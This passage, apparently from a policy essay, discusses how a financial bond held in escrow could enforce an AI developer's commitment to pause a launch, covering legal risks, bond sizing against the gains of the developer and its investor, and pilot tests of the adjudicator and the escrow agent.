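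An escrow agent that faces competing claims can hand the money to a court and withdraw. If the developer and the holder are the only parties to the case, they can settle it and ask the court to return the bond, so the charity must be able to take part too.

A government can override private arrangements. In 1933, Congress voided terms in private contracts that required payment in gold, and the Supreme Court upheld this 5–4 two years later. A government that wanted a pause to end could likewise pass a law returning the bond, or order a bank to release it. Keeping the money in another country would make such an order harder to enforce, but the government could still threaten the bank's business at home.

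### What a pilot would need to show

A pilot could begin with a minor product instead of a frontier model. The developer would agree not to launch it until an adjudicator had approved its safeguards. The parties would need a real reason to launch early, or the pilot would barely test whether the agreement holds when they want to escape it.

Suppose an early launch would be worth $20 million to the developer and $5 million to its main investor. A $30 million bond should deter the launch because it exceeds their joint gain of $25 million. A $22 million bond exceeds only the developer's gain, so it should deter the launch only if the investor doesn't compensate the developer for losing the bond. Pilots with bonds of both sizes could show whether investors make such payments. The developer and the investor should give a neutral party sealed estimates of their gains at the start, and let an auditor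 examine payments between them for a year afterward.

The adjudicator also needs to be accurate. Researchers could test this by staging cases in which they know whether the developer has broken the rule. If the adjudicator judged all 30 of 30 such cases correctly, its true error rate could still be almost 10% at the 95% confidence level. Each decision should come within days, because a developer can do a lot of training during a long hearing.

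The escrow agent's part is easier to test. Once the money is in place, the developer and the holder should sign a genuine instruction to return it, and the agent should refuse.
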